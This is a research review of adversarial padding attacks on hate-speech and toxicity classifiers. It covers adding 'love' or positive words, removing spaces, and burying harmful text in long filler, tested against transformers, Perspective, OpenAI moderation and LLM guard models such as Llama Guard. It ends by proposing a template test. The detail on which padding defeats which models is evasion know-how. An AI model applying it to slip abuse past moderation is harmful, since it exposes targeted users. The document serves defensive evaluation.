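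Gröndahl and colleagues also tested removing spaces by itself, which shows how much "love" contributed. The scores are again F1 on the hateful class. For some models, the starting scores in the paper's "love" table differ from those in its other tests, but Pajola's thesis reports the same experiment with starting scores that match.

| Models | Original text | Spaces removed | Spaces removed and "love" added |
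|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Character neural network | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| The five word models | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Removing the spaces had already made the word models fail, because they recognise only whole words from a fixed vocabulary and treat a message without spaces as one unknown word. They no longer detect "hate", so they can't weigh "love" against it. The character models could still detect the letters of "hate" in the joined text, and adding "love" lowered their F1 by only another 0.01 or 0.02.

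The researchers added "love" as well as removing the spaces because a model might treat an unknown word as hateful or harmless, and they wanted to push the decision towards harmless. The results for the seven models are weak evidence that this worked, since removing the spaces accounts for almost the whole drop. The evidence from Perspective is better because Pajola recorded lower scores with "love" than without it for all nine joined test sentences.

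Aalto University's *How to evade hate speech filters with "love"* (2019), a blog post from the research group, correctly describes the combination of removing spaces and adding "love". It also explains why word models are so sensitive to missing spaces. This sensitivity is specific to models with whole-word vocabularies. Transformers usually split an unfamiliar string into shorter pieces that are in their vocabulary, so joining the words does not reduce a sentence to a single unknown word. Adding words works differently, because it leaves the original message intact and every model can still process it.

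### Positive words and transformers

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023), in *No offence, Bert*, tested publicly available transformers by adding up to nine positive words to the phrase "I hate you". The words came from SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates words for positivity. If a model scored the phrase alone below 0.5, they used "I hate you dumbass" instead. If the score was still above 0.5 after nine added words, they kept adding words until it fell below 0.5 or the text reached the model's maximum length.

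These are the scores for seven of the English models, where 0.5 is the threshold.

| Words added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| RoBERTa | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ELECTRA | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| HateBERT (ToxiGen) | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
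| RoBERTa (Facebook) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa (Skolkovo) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MuRIL, apparently with the longer phrase | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Berezin and colleagues say that they tested 14 English models and that adding nine words was enough to change the prediction of almost every one. Their full table has 14 series of scores, but two appear to be second runs of the same model with the longer phrase, so they seem to have tested fewer than 14 models. Three of the series started below 0.5, which means the text was not classified as toxic even before the words were added. Eight of the other eleven, still a high proportion, ended below 0.5 after nine words.

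How many positive words it takes to avoid a flag also depends on the threshold. BERT's score for the phrase fell below 0.5 after seven words were added, but a site that flagged only scores above 0.8 would have missed the phrase after two.

Two models withstood much more padding. The Skolkovo model's score fell below 0.5 only after 23 positive words. MuRIL still gave a high score after 252 words, when the text had reached its maximum length. The researchers do not explain why. The Skolkovo model has the same basic design as the RoBERTa model whose score fell to 0.13, so the difference between them probably comes from how the Skolkovo model's developers trained it.

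Adding more positive words did not always lower the score. HateBERT's score rose from 0.88 to 1.00 with the first positive word, dropped to 0.11 with the fourth and was back up to 0.39 after eight. Facebook's model stayed at 1.00 for seven words, fell to 0.03 with the eighth and rose to 0.59 with the ninth. In a classifier that adds up word weights, a word with a negative weight would lower the score every time. The scores from these transformers evidently depended on particular words and combinations. Each series follows only one sequence of words, so another nine positive words, or the same nine in a different order, might have given quite different numbers.

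Putting the positive words before the phrase worked only slightly less well than putting them after it. Adding a label that openly said the words were meant for a bot hardly changed the results. Berezin and colleagues also lowered the toxicity scores that commercial services gave, by amounts that varied widely.

However, the researchers did not try neutral words. Nine positive words after "I hate you" make up three quarters of the text, so the scores could have fallen because the words were positive, because there were so many of them, or because the text no longer looked like a sentence. A run with nine neutral words would have helped to separate these causes. The experiment shows that padding can fool a transformer, but not how much of the effect comes from the words being positive.

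### From one phrase to real comments

A short phrase like "I hate you" is also easy to disguise with positive words because it contains only one strongly hostile word, whereas a real abusive comment may contain several. In a separate experiment on defences, Berezin and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, on a dataset of toxic comments from Jigsaw and first tested how padding affected it. Adding fifty positive words reduced its F1 score on toxic comments only from 0.80 to 0.79.

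That effect is much smaller than in the phrase tests, where one added word lowered a DistilBERT model's score from 0.95 to 0.45. It is also much smaller than what Gröndahl and colleagues found in 2018, when adding 10 to 50 common words to Wikipedia comments reduced the F1 of both character models by at least 0.25. Differences in the words and the test data could account for some of the gap, but the evidence that loose words make a classifier miss real abusive comments comes mainly from models older than transformers.

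Adding whole sentences had a larger effect. Fifteen positive sentences reduced the same DistilBERT model's F1 from 0.80 to 0.44. The researchers took their sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which is drawn from film reviews. For their tests on single phrases, they used only sentences of at least 100 characters. Fifteen sentences of that length would total 1,500 characters, which is longer than many comments people post.

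In the single-phrase tests, adding one sentence was often enough to prevent a flag. The Skolkovo model's score, which had stayed high with 22 positive words added, dropped from 0.999 to 0.002, and the score of a RoBERTa model trained on ToxiGen dropped from 0.962 to 0.001. Berezin and colleagues chose sentences because a modern language model can easily recognise a string of unconnected words as unnatural. Grammar may well be part of why the sentences worked, but a 100-character sentence also contains more words than most of the word tests used.

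Adding a sentence did not always lower the score more than adding words. One sentence lowered ELECTRA's score from 0.90 to 0.23, while three positive words had lowered it to 0.06. MuRIL had resisted added words best, but we can't tell from the sentence test whether it also resists sentences, because the researchers report that test only for a phrase that MuRIL scored at 0.13 before they added anything.

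Adding one sentence has less effect when the original message is long. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, added a legitimate sentence to spam emails and tested six neural networks. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 7 percentage points for five of them. About half of the test emails were legitimate and unaltered, so the fall on spam alone would be roughly twice as large. For the sixth, a convolutional network, the table shows a fall from 99% to 59%, which contradicts the paper's statement that all six models were highly resilient to this attack.

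### Other languages

Berezin and colleagues asked native speakers to translate the phrases and some of the positive words into Russian, German, French, Portuguese, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. The table in the main text appears to contain labelling errors, because its French and Turkish scores are identical to the appendix's scores for a Spanish and a Russian model. The appendix's labels are probably correct, since it lists each model along with its language.

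On that reading, nine of eleven series ended below 0.5 after nine words. The Vietnamese model was the most fragile, falling from 0.996 to 0.008 after a single word. A Spanish model fell from 0.970 to 0.396 after three words and to 0.045 after nine. The Turkish series went from 0.977 to 0.622, so the phrase would still have been flagged. The French series rose from 0.749 to 0.834 after the first word, fell below 0.5 after seven, and ended back above it at 0.511.

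Five of the eleven series, including the French and Turkish ones, come from models named Detoxify, so the eleven series are not independent tests. The languages belong to three families, so the weakness is probably not specific to English. But one Vietnamese model is not enough evidence that Vietnamese classifiers in general are more fragile, especially since each language had its own translated words as well as its own model.

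The researchers also mixed languages. Adding nine Russian words to "I hate you" lowered one multilingual model's score from 0.971 to 0.369, and adding Spanish words lowered it to 0.384. Someone who reads only English would have little reason to think the added words softened the insult. The scores were again erratic. A Russian model's score for a Russian phrase fell from 0.814 to 0.290 after two English words were added, then rose to 0.754 after the third.

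### Would a reader still find the message hostile?

Padding by definition leaves a message's meaning unchanged, but neither Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) nor Berezin and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge the padded texts. Gröndahl's team assumed that readers can tell where the added material begins, and Berezin's team expected readers to ignore the positive words.

It is safe to assume that a long racist tweet is still toxic when followed by a list of unrelated words. The assumption is less safe for "I hate you" followed by nine cheerful words, which some readers might take as a joke between friends. If a third of raters no longer found the text toxic, a classifier that predicts raters' responses should give it a somewhat lower score. A fall from 0.90 to 0.07 would still be far too large, but part of it would not be an error.

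The two papers also tested different kinds of text. The hateful test texts in the 2018 experiment were real tweets and comments that people had labelled as hate speech or personal attacks. "I hate you" is toxic but not hate speech, so the word tests on transformers provide evidence about insults and only indirect evidence about how those models would treat hate speech with positive words added.

### A prediction about better models

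An Aalto University blog post predicted that more complex models would not solve the problem, because their classifications would still depend on prevalence. The seven models from 2018 mostly fit this prediction, though the three-class logistic regression was a partial exception.

Many of the transformers tested in 2023 were as easy to fool as the older models, but MuRIL still gave a high toxicity score to an insult followed by 252 positive words. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that enough harmless text will sway any classifier, at least within the length a model can accept. MuRIL might have learned to react to "dumbass" whatever surrounded it, as a keyword filter would, and a test with one insulting phrase cannot rule that out.

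## Do today's moderation services and language models still miss it?

Language models built for moderation still miss a lot of harmful text when a long harmless passage surrounds it. There is much less evidence about short hateful comments with a few friendly words added. The main tests of padding on commercial services date from 2023 and used very short phrases. The companies can also replace the models they use without telling anyone.

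### Perspective from 2017 to 2023

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) used Perspective's demonstration website to score nine of its own hostile examples on 24 February 2017. The sentences, mostly insults about climate change and the US election, scored between 0.79 and 0.91 for toxicity. After the researchers misspelt the insults or broke them up with dots or spaces, the scores fell to between 0.02 and 0.20.

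The tests did not include adding friendly words. The closest change was adding "not", which turns an insult into a denial of one. This lowered the scores by only 0.06 to 0.15, so sentences saying that people were not stupid still scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The 2017 model's scores depended strongly on how an insult was spelled and only weakly on this change in the words around it.

Gröndahl and colleagues repeated the test in 2018 with the same altered sentences. The sentences now scored between 0.38 and 0.94, and the researchers concluded that Jigsaw had updated the model. Six of the nine would still have gone unflagged at a threshold of 0.8. The examples had been public since 2017, so the retest can't show whether the new model coped with misspellings in general or only with ones its developers already knew about.

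Joining all the words together and adding "love" brought all nine sentences below 0.40. Perspective then described scores up to that level as "unlikely to be considered toxic". Eight of the nine scored either 0.35 or 0.37, down from between 0.88 and 0.98. Such similar scores suggest that the model recognised very little of the joined text. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues had found that most misspelt and random words scored 0.34. Pajola's results without "love" show that the word did lower the scores, but only on text that the model could barely process.

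In 2023, Berezin and colleagues tested adding words to a hostile phrase without changing the phrase itself. Perspective scored their phrase 0.899 with one positive word added and 0.853 with sixteen. A site with a threshold of 0.8 would have flagged it every time, although they describe Perspective as vulnerable to their method. They give no score for the phrase alone, so the first word may have lowered the score by more than the next fifteen did. When they added words in another language, Perspective could not identify the language and returned an error instead of a score, so a site would need its own rule for unscored messages.

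| Test | Text | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | nine sentences | insults misspelt or broken up | 0.79 to 0.91 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| 2018 | same nine sentences | same as in 2017 | 0.88 to 0.99 | 0.38 to 0.94 |
| 2018 | same nine sentences | words joined and "love" added | 0.88 to 0.99 | 0.15 to 0.37 |
| 2023 | one short phrase | sixteen positive words added | 0.90 (with one word) | 0.85 |

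Only the first two rows can be compared fairly, because only they apply the same changes to the same sentences. The table does not show that Perspective became better at resisting padding. The earlier changes hid the insult from the model, but the 2023 change left it visible, so the 2017 model might have scored the 2023 phrase just as highly. The model had also changed. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023), a benchmark of Perspective's weaknesses, mentions an update that Perspective's developers described in 2022. The 2023 result also comes from only one phrase, which is a very small sample.

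### Updates without notice

Perspective's scores are hard to compare over time, even for identical texts. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting users choose a fixed version. It announced updates only in a discussion group, and said it could not announce all of them there.

Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that researchers use to test language models. About 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

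A researcher running a padding test could easily mistake an update of this kind for an effect of the added words. If they score a message in March and its padded version in June, the difference in scores may come from retraining. Scoring both versions in the same session avoids most of this problem, but another researcher still can't repeat the test on the same model later.

Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. Sixteen added words fit easily within that limit, but fifteen long sentences, like those Berezin's team used to test DistilBERT, would not.

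Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access after February 2026 and is not helping customers move to another service. It says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve some of the record. Researchers will be able to compare other classifiers with Perspective on those texts, but a padding test needs scores for new versions of a text. Nobody will be able to get those scores after Perspective closes unless Jigsaw releases the models, as Hartmann's team has asked.

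### OpenAI's moderation service

Berezin and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's moderation model, "stable" and "latest". These are both versions' scores for a short English phrase with positive words added.

| Positive words added | "Stable" | "Latest" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.946 |
| 10 | 0.421 | 0.847 |
| 12 | 0.427 | 0.740 |
| 14 | 0.426 | 0.665 |
| 16 | 0.265 | 0.716 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the stable version would have missed the phrase once it had ten or more added words, while the latest version would have flagged it even with sixteen. At a threshold of 0.8, the latest version would also have missed it once it had eleven or more added words.

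The tests with foreign words are easier to interpret because they include scores for the unpadded text. Nine German words lowered the stable version's score for an English phrase from 0.888 to 0.283 and the latest version's from 0.872 to 0.489. Nine French words lowered them to 0.424 and 0.579. The latest version's score fell less in all three languages, although it initially rose to 0.981 with German words. Like the rest of the study, these tests included no comparison with neutral words.

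These results are now out of date. By 2026 OpenAI offered its moderation models under the single name "omni-moderation-latest", and Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model behind that name may change. A new padding test would therefore apply only to the model in use that day.

### A large audit that left padding out

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger audit of commercial services. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In separate experiments, they measured accuracy on four datasets, replaced the name of one social group with that of another, and estimated how much each word contributed to a score, but they did not test padding.

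The table shows their results on two of the datasets, both written by people. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments with mostly explicit abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains more stereotypes and indirect insults.

| Service | Misses, Civil Comments | False alarms, Civil Comments | Misses, SBIC | False alarms, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 25% | 13% |
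| Google Natural Language | 2% | 58% | 22% | 50% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28% | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| Perspective | 21% | 3% | 55% | 22% |

Padding can cause a miss only if the service would otherwise have flagged the message. Perspective and OpenAI already missed more than half of the hateful texts in SBIC, so a writer who used indirect language often didn't need extra words. Google's service missed very little, but it also flagged most of the harmless comments in Civil Comments, so its low miss rate is weak evidence that it can recognise hate.

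The researchers noticed that all five services seemed to do better on the longer texts in Civil Comments, which average 48 words. This doesn't rule out dilution, because the extra words in a long abusive comment may be abusive too, and the datasets also differ in how explicit the abuse is. A test of dilution has to add harmless text to the same message.

In the third experiment, the services often relied on words for social groups, such as "black", when they predicted hate speech. A single word can therefore still raise a commercial service's score without expressing hostility. *Lost in Moderation* did not test whether friendly words lower the score as easily, which it could have done by adding a harmless sentence to each text and comparing the scores.

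### Finding hostile sentences in a long text

More recent experiments have examined dilution in language models, mostly with texts much longer than a comment. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, October 2025) tested LLaMA-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using sentences from three datasets covering hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments.

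They first showed the models one sentence at a time. The models caught 94% to 98% of the toxic comments, 77% to 89% of the offensive sentences and 71% to 90% of the hate speech. The models also raised many false alarms. Only 28% to 47% of the sentences they flagged in the toxic comments dataset were toxic.

The researchers then gave each model a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. To isolate the effect of dilution, they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. The lists had 20 to 200 sentences, with 10 to 100 harmful ones, and the researchers repeated each combination 128 times with different sentences. As the lists grew, all three models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences, and a smaller share of the sentences they flagged were harmful. The paper graphs these declines but doesn't give the exact values.

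The fall in recall is better evidence of dilution than the fall in precision. Suppose a model always catches 18 of 20 harmful sentences and always flags 10% of harmless ones. With 20 harmless sentences, it raises 2 false alarms, so 18 of the 20 sentences it flags are harmful and its precision is 0.90. With 180 harmless sentences, it raises 18 false alarms and its precision drops to 0.50, even though it treats each sentence as before. The added harmless sentences can't explain the lower recall in this way, because the number of harmful sentences stayed the same.

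The share of sentences the models flagged as harmful stayed close to the true share, but they picked more of the wrong sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a long list may help a model estimate how common harmful sentences are without giving it enough evidence to identify them. The models also tended to find harmful sentences more reliably near the beginning of the list than near the end.

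Searching a list in this way is a different task from scoring a comment. A model that finds 15 of 20 hostile sentences has a recall of only 0.75, yet it has found more than enough to flag the whole text. A padded comment may contain just one hostile sentence, and a model that misses it misses the comment. The list task also requires the model to report the right numbers, so it can make a kind of error that scoring doesn't allow. So although the study shows that harmless text can distract a language model, its results can't be converted into a miss rate for padded comments.

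### Moderation models and harmless filler

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, August 2026) comes closer, because each model gives one verdict on the whole text. The study tested open language models trained to screen what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots reply. Chen, Wu and Hu took texts from 17 safety benchmarks, covering toxicity and other harms such as dangerous instructions, and surrounded each one with neutral Wikipedia passages. The finished texts were 256 to 32,768 words long.

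The researchers count 15 systems, but two models appear twice, once in a strict setting and once in a loose one. The averages below cover the 13 separate models, using the strict setting for those two. Each figure is the percentage of harmful texts that the model flagged.

| Model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 models | 76% | 64% | 45% | 25% |
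| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% |

The models differ so much that dilution can't be an unavoidable property of language models. With 4,096 words, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught nearly as many harmful texts as it did with 256, while WildGuard, which had started slightly ahead of it, caught only one in seven. Some of the failures at the greatest length happened because a few models stopped answering in the required format, as WildGuard did on 40% of the texts.

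To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues filled a second set of texts with copies of the harmful passage. As the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average recall fell from 85% to 68% with this filler and from 76% to 25% with neutral filler. Length alone therefore accounted for some of the loss, but dilution seems to have accounted for most of it. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of dilution somewhat, since repeating the harmful passage also gives the model many chances to detect it.

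The results for 256-word texts are the most relevant to comment sections, though 256 words is still long for a comment. Half of the Wikipedia comments that Gröndahl and colleagues used had 42 words or fewer. At 256 words, average recall was 9 percentage points lower with neutral filler than with copies of the harmful passage. This suggests that dilution can cause misses in long comments, but the effect is far smaller than at 32,768 words.

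The kind of filler may matter as well as the amount. In a smaller test with six of the models, Chen and colleagues put the same harmful passages into chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia articles. At 256 words, the models caught 84% of the passages in code but only 69% of those in conversations. Offsetting could explain this if the models treat ordinary conversation as stronger evidence of harmlessness than code. But the test used only about 50 harmful passages at each length, and the researchers didn't investigate the difference or add deliberately friendly words.

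Researchers looked inside six models to see how filler text dilutes a harmful passage. As the Wikipedia filler grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention going to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier value. Removing the filler raised recall from 48% to 70% on average. Increasing attention to the harmful passage in a few selected attention heads raised recall by at most 6 percentage points. Competition for attention in those heads therefore explains part of the loss, but the experiment leaves most of it unexplained.

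Neither study of long texts included the largest commercial language models. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) reports that repeated rewriting got harmful messages past several language-model moderators more than 92% of the time, but that overall figure doesn't isolate the effect of added words.

### Do people pad messages in practice?

All of these tests used texts that researchers had altered or assembled. Neither Gröndahl and colleagues nor Berezin and colleagues report finding padded hate speech on a real site. Berezin and colleagues describe an insult followed by cheerful words and a note saying that those words are for a bot, but they present it as an illustration rather than a real post. *Lost in Moderation* did not look for the practice either. This research therefore doesn't show whether people pad hateful messages, or how often.

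Spam is different. Lowd and Meek found that by 2004 many spam messages contained random words. Spammers send the same advertisement to huge numbers of people, so they can recover the cost of testing which words work. Someone who insults a stranger in a comment section has less reason to do that testing. But on sites that use Talk, the warnings let a writer check a new wording with almost no effort.

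Sites like these could supply the missing evidence. If their software keeps both the original and revised versions of a comment, researchers could count how often writers leave the hostile part unchanged and add harmless words. Hosseini and colleagues proposed temporarily blocking people who repeatedly fail to get a comment past the threshold. A site that kept the records needed for this could also study what those people changed.

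People can also dilute hostile text by accident. Someone may write three paragraphs about a football match and end with a racist remark about one of the players. That comment poses much the same problem for a model as a deliberately padded one, but a count of attempts to evade moderation would not include it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own texts were artificial and call for collections of long texts from real interactions, which would include such cases.

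## How can templates test for this failure?

A developer can test for this failure by adding a harmless phrase to hostile sentences that a classifier already flags, then counting how many it no longer flags. Templates make it easy to produce enough sentences for a meaningful result. *HateCheck* supplies suitable sentences but does not include this test. Researchers in two related fields have worked out most of the method.

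### What average accuracy hides

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, which are labelled messages they didn't use for training. These messages normally come from the same source as the training messages, so they have the same gaps. If few hateful messages in the collection have friendly words added to them, the held-out data will contain few of them too.

Suppose a held-out set contains 10,000 messages, 500 of them hateful, and only 5 of those 500 are padded with positive words. Missing all 5 lowers a classifier's accuracy by 0.05 percentage points and its recall by 1 point, which few developers would notice. A negative weight for "love" improves the classifier's scores on ordinary messages, so a developer who compares two versions by held-out accuracy may even choose the one that is easier to fool.

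In *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a gap of this kind in how models handle negation. They tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. On held-out sentences containing a negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%. The researchers then generated sentences about airlines with neutral words between the negation and the positive word, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". BERT got 74% of these wrong and RoBERTa 30%. The switch from films to airlines probably doesn't explain the errors, because both models were almost perfect on short airline sentences with a clearly positive or negative word, such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary".

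### Invariance and directional tests

CheckList, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, treats a model as a black box. The tester needs only the texts that go in and the answers that come out, so the method also works on commercial services. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers, like the functional tests in *HateCheck*.
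- An invariance test changes a text in a way that should not affect the answer, and the model fails if the answer changes.
- A directional test changes a text so that the answer should move in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs from the same model, so nobody has to label the original text. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) applies it to programs that moderate sound recordings.

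One of CheckList's directional tests added friendly phrases such as "You are extraordinary" to tweets addressed to airlines. A model failed if its sentiment score dropped by more than 0.1. Microsoft's service failed on 12.6% of the tweets, Google's on 12.4%, RoBERTa on 10.2%, Amazon's on 1.4% and BERT on 0.2%. These results are from 2019 and 2020, but they show that adding a friendly phrase can move a score in the wrong direction, as it sometimes did in the transformers that Berezin and colleagues tested.

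In an invariance test, which was closer to neutral padding, the researchers added random web addresses and usernames to the tweets. They counted a failure when the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. The five models failed on 7.4% to 24.8% of the tweets.

Adding praise to a complaint should raise its sentiment score, but a toxicity classifier should still flag a threat followed by praise. Requiring exactly the same toxicity score would be too strict, since raters might find the version with praise slightly less toxic. A more reasonable test checks whether the classifier still flags the message and records any fall in score separately.

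Templates let a tester cover many wordings quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked without help wrote about 7 cases per test and found an average of 2.2 significant bugs. A second group, given a list of abilities to test, wrote 5 cases per test and found 5.5 bugs. A third group, given the same list and template tools, wrote 198 cases per test and found 6.2 bugs. Knowing what to test therefore seems to have mattered more than having templates, although each group had only six people.

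### Fixed phrases in language inference

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) tested padding on the same task as SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They added a phrase that is always true, such as "and true is true", to the second sentence. The phrase adds no information, so the right answer stays the same.

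The most accurate of the six models on unaltered text fell from 74.2% accuracy to 47.2% with the first phrase and 39.5% with the second, "and false is not true". Random guessing would get 33%. The other five models started between 63.5% and 73.7%, and fell to between 50.0% and 58.3% with the first phrase and between 43.7% and 52.4% with the second.

The researchers had included the second phrase because models often treated "not" as a sign of contradiction. If they had tested only that phrase, they could easily have blamed the whole fall on "not". But for five of the six models, most of the fall also occurred with "and true is true". Naik and colleagues also found that the models more often answered that the sentences were unrelated, probably because the added words made the two sentences less alike. The models did not wrongly answer "contradiction" more often than before. A padding test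 for toxicity likewise needs a neutral phrase, to separate the effect of positive words from the effect of adding any words at all.

People coped with the added words much better. Their answers matched the original labels 91% of the time on sentences with "and true is true", and 85% of the time when the phrase was added five times to the first sentence. The researchers considered this similar to ordinary agreement on the task, so the added words had not made the questions much harder for people.

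A model can pass a test that always uses the same phrase without learning to ignore irrelevant phrases in general. When Naik and colleagues retrained a simple recurrent network on examples containing "and false is not true", its accuracy with that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. Its accuracy was only 49.0% with "green is not red", which it had not seen in training. The network had learned to ignore only the phrase it was trained on, so a good test should include phrases the developers did not use in training.

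### What *HateCheck* covers

Röttger and colleagues began with 59 abilities that a hate speech classifier might need, drawn from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. They excluded abilities that depend on a conversation and those where people disagree about the right label, such as recognising hateful humour. This left 29 functions, each with its own test. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hateful text, and eleven cover harmless text that resembles it. For example, one test includes "I hate immigrants" and another includes "I love immigrants".

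The researchers generated 3,495 test sentences from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. The template "I hate [IDENTITY]", for example, has one slot, which they filled with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The test sentences average about nine words.

Five trained annotators then labelled each sentence. For 99.4% of the sentences, at least four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed the other 22 sentences and all those made from the same templates. This removed 173 sentences in total and left 3,728. Removing whole templates kept the number of sentences about each group balanced.

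This balance can reveal problems that an average hides. A BERT model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets correctly labelled only 35% of the templated sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% of the same sentences about the other groups. The same model was 91.5% accurate on held-out tweets, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 94%.

The model's accuracy on all of *HateCheck* was 63.2%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because 69% of *HateCheck*'s sentences are hateful. The model classified 75.5% of the hateful sentences correctly but only 36.0% of the harmless ones. Many of its errors were on denials of hate, replies that condemn hate, and reclaimed slurs.

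### The tests closest to padding

None of *HateCheck*'s 29 functions adds an unrelated positive phrase to a hateful sentence. The two closest are F14, which expresses hate by negating a positive statement, and F27, which removes a space between words. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each system labelled correctly for these two functions and for plain expressions of hatred (F1).

| Function | BERT, Davidson and colleagues' tweets | BERT, a second Twitter dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
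|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: plain hatred | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| F14: negated positive statement | 85.0% | 60.7% | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| F27: missing space | 68.1% | 51.1% | 80.1% | 13.5% |

SiftNinja, a commercial service, labelled nearly everything as harmless, so its results are weak evidence about any particular function. The researchers tested Perspective in December 2020 and SiftNinja in January 2021.

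F14 includes sentences such as "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter". The positive idea is part of the hateful statement, so the classifier has to combine it with "not" to get the meaning. In a padded message, the positive words are separate from the attack, and the classifier should ignore them. A model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

F27, which tests whether a classifier recognises words that run together, is more directly related to the 2018 padding experiments. Röttger and colleagues cite Gröndahl and colleagues for this function and for two others about spelling, but none of the three includes the added "love". Failing F27 therefore does not show how a classifier handles extra words.

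A third function, F17, phrases hate as an opinion, as in "I think that [IDENTITY] should all be killed". The opening words add a little neutral padding, though they are also grammatically part of the attack. Perspective labelled 98.5% of these sentences correctly, and the two BERT models labelled 85.7% and 75.9% correctly.

A classifier can pass parts of *HateCheck* because of the same weakness that padding exploits. The invented classifier has a bias of −1 and weights of 2.5 for "hate" and −2.5 for "love". If "immigrants" has a weight of 0, "I hate immigrants" scores 0.82 and "I love immigrants" scores 0.03, so with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier gets both right. But adding "love" to the end of the hateful sentence lowers its score to 0.27, so a good *HateCheck* score does not show that a classifier resists padding.

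A later suite for hate speech containing emoji, from *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), comes closer. One of its seven functions has 440 test cases in which a positive emoji is added to a clearly hateful sentence. The suite also has versions with the emoji removed or replaced by words, so a tester can see whether the emoji changed the classifier's output.

None of the functions adds a neutral emoji to hateful text, so if a classifier misses the sentence with a smiling face, the tester can't tell whether any other emoji would have had the same effect. An emoji can also change the tone of a sentence. A smiling face after a threat may suggest that the writer is enjoying it, whereas a remark about the weather has no obvious connection to the threat.

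### A phrase-insertion test

A better test would compare three versions of each hostile sentence: the original, one with a positive phrase and one with a neutral phrase of the same length. The template is simple:

[hostile sentence] [phrase]

The tester starts with hostile sentences that the classifier flags at the threshold the site uses, because sentences it already misses can't show whether padding causes a miss. *HateCheck*'s hateful sentences would be a convenient source. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HateCheck*, the dataset also records which simpler hateful sentence a more complicated one came from, so a tester could check whether padding affects one more than the other.

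The added phrases should differ in positivity and as little else as possible. "It is a wonderful morning" and "It is a Tuesday morning" have the same number of words and nearly the same structure. Since transformers split some words into several pieces, the tester should also check that both phrases have the same number of pieces. Neither phrase should comment on the hostile sentence, as "Only joking" would, because that might change how a reader understands the message.

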